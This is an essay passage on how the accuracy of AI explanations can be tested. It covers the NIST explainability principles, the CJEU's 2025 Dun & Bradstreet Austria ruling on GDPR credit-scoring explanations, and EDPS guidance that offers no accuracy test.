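"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" surveys how researchers have tested explanations but does not recommend a method. For the meaningful principle, it lists forward simulation, task performance and satisfaction ratings on Hoffman's scale. For accuracy, it lists deleting important pixels, randomising a model's weights and asking people to evaluate the explanations, though Jacovi and Goldberg reject human evaluation as a test of faithfulness. An evaluator could find useful tests in the survey but would have to decide which to use and what score is good enough.

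Phillips and colleagues also asked whether humans meet the same principles, and concluded that people's accounts of their own decisions are largely unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Replacing the bank's model with a loan officer would therefore not guarantee an accurate explanation either.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court had already ruled the explanation inadequate, and there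 were now signs that it was also false.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The court held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

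The words "actually applied" make accuracy part of the requirement, because a believable description of some other procedure would not satisfy them. Checking that accuracy is harder. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The Vienna court worried that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false ones unchecked.

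Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, thought people should be able to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The judges did not adopt this wording or set a test of their own. They answered that CK could request the profile that led to the refusal, and that the company would have to explain why its result differed from the one she received.

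That helps CK, who knew something was wrong because a good score had apparently led to a refusal. But someone given a false explanation that fits the decision, such as "income too low" when the model relied on postcode, sees no discrepancy to ask about.

The ruling does create an opportunity to test explanations. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An expert working for the regulator could run the model with altered data and compare the results with the explanation. But the judges described the regulator's task as balancing the rights of the two sides, and gave no instructions for testing accuracy. US credit rules also require accurate reasons but, as Shanklin and colleagues showed, do not specify how to divide the blame between factors that act together.

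Later guidance for the EU's own institutions doesn't fill the gap. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) treats explainability as a prerequisite for using AI on personal data, but says that explainability alone does not meet the duty to inform the people affected. To make a system explainable, the EDPS suggests documenting it, considering techniques such as LIME or SHAP, and analysing its outputs statistically. Its advice on explainability includes no test of whether the explanations are accurate. In one example, a LIME heatmap shows which parts of a chest X-ray a model focused on, and the EDPS assumes the heatmap is accurate. A hospital could follow this advice and still give its radiologists heatmaps as unreliable as those Zhou and colleagues tested.
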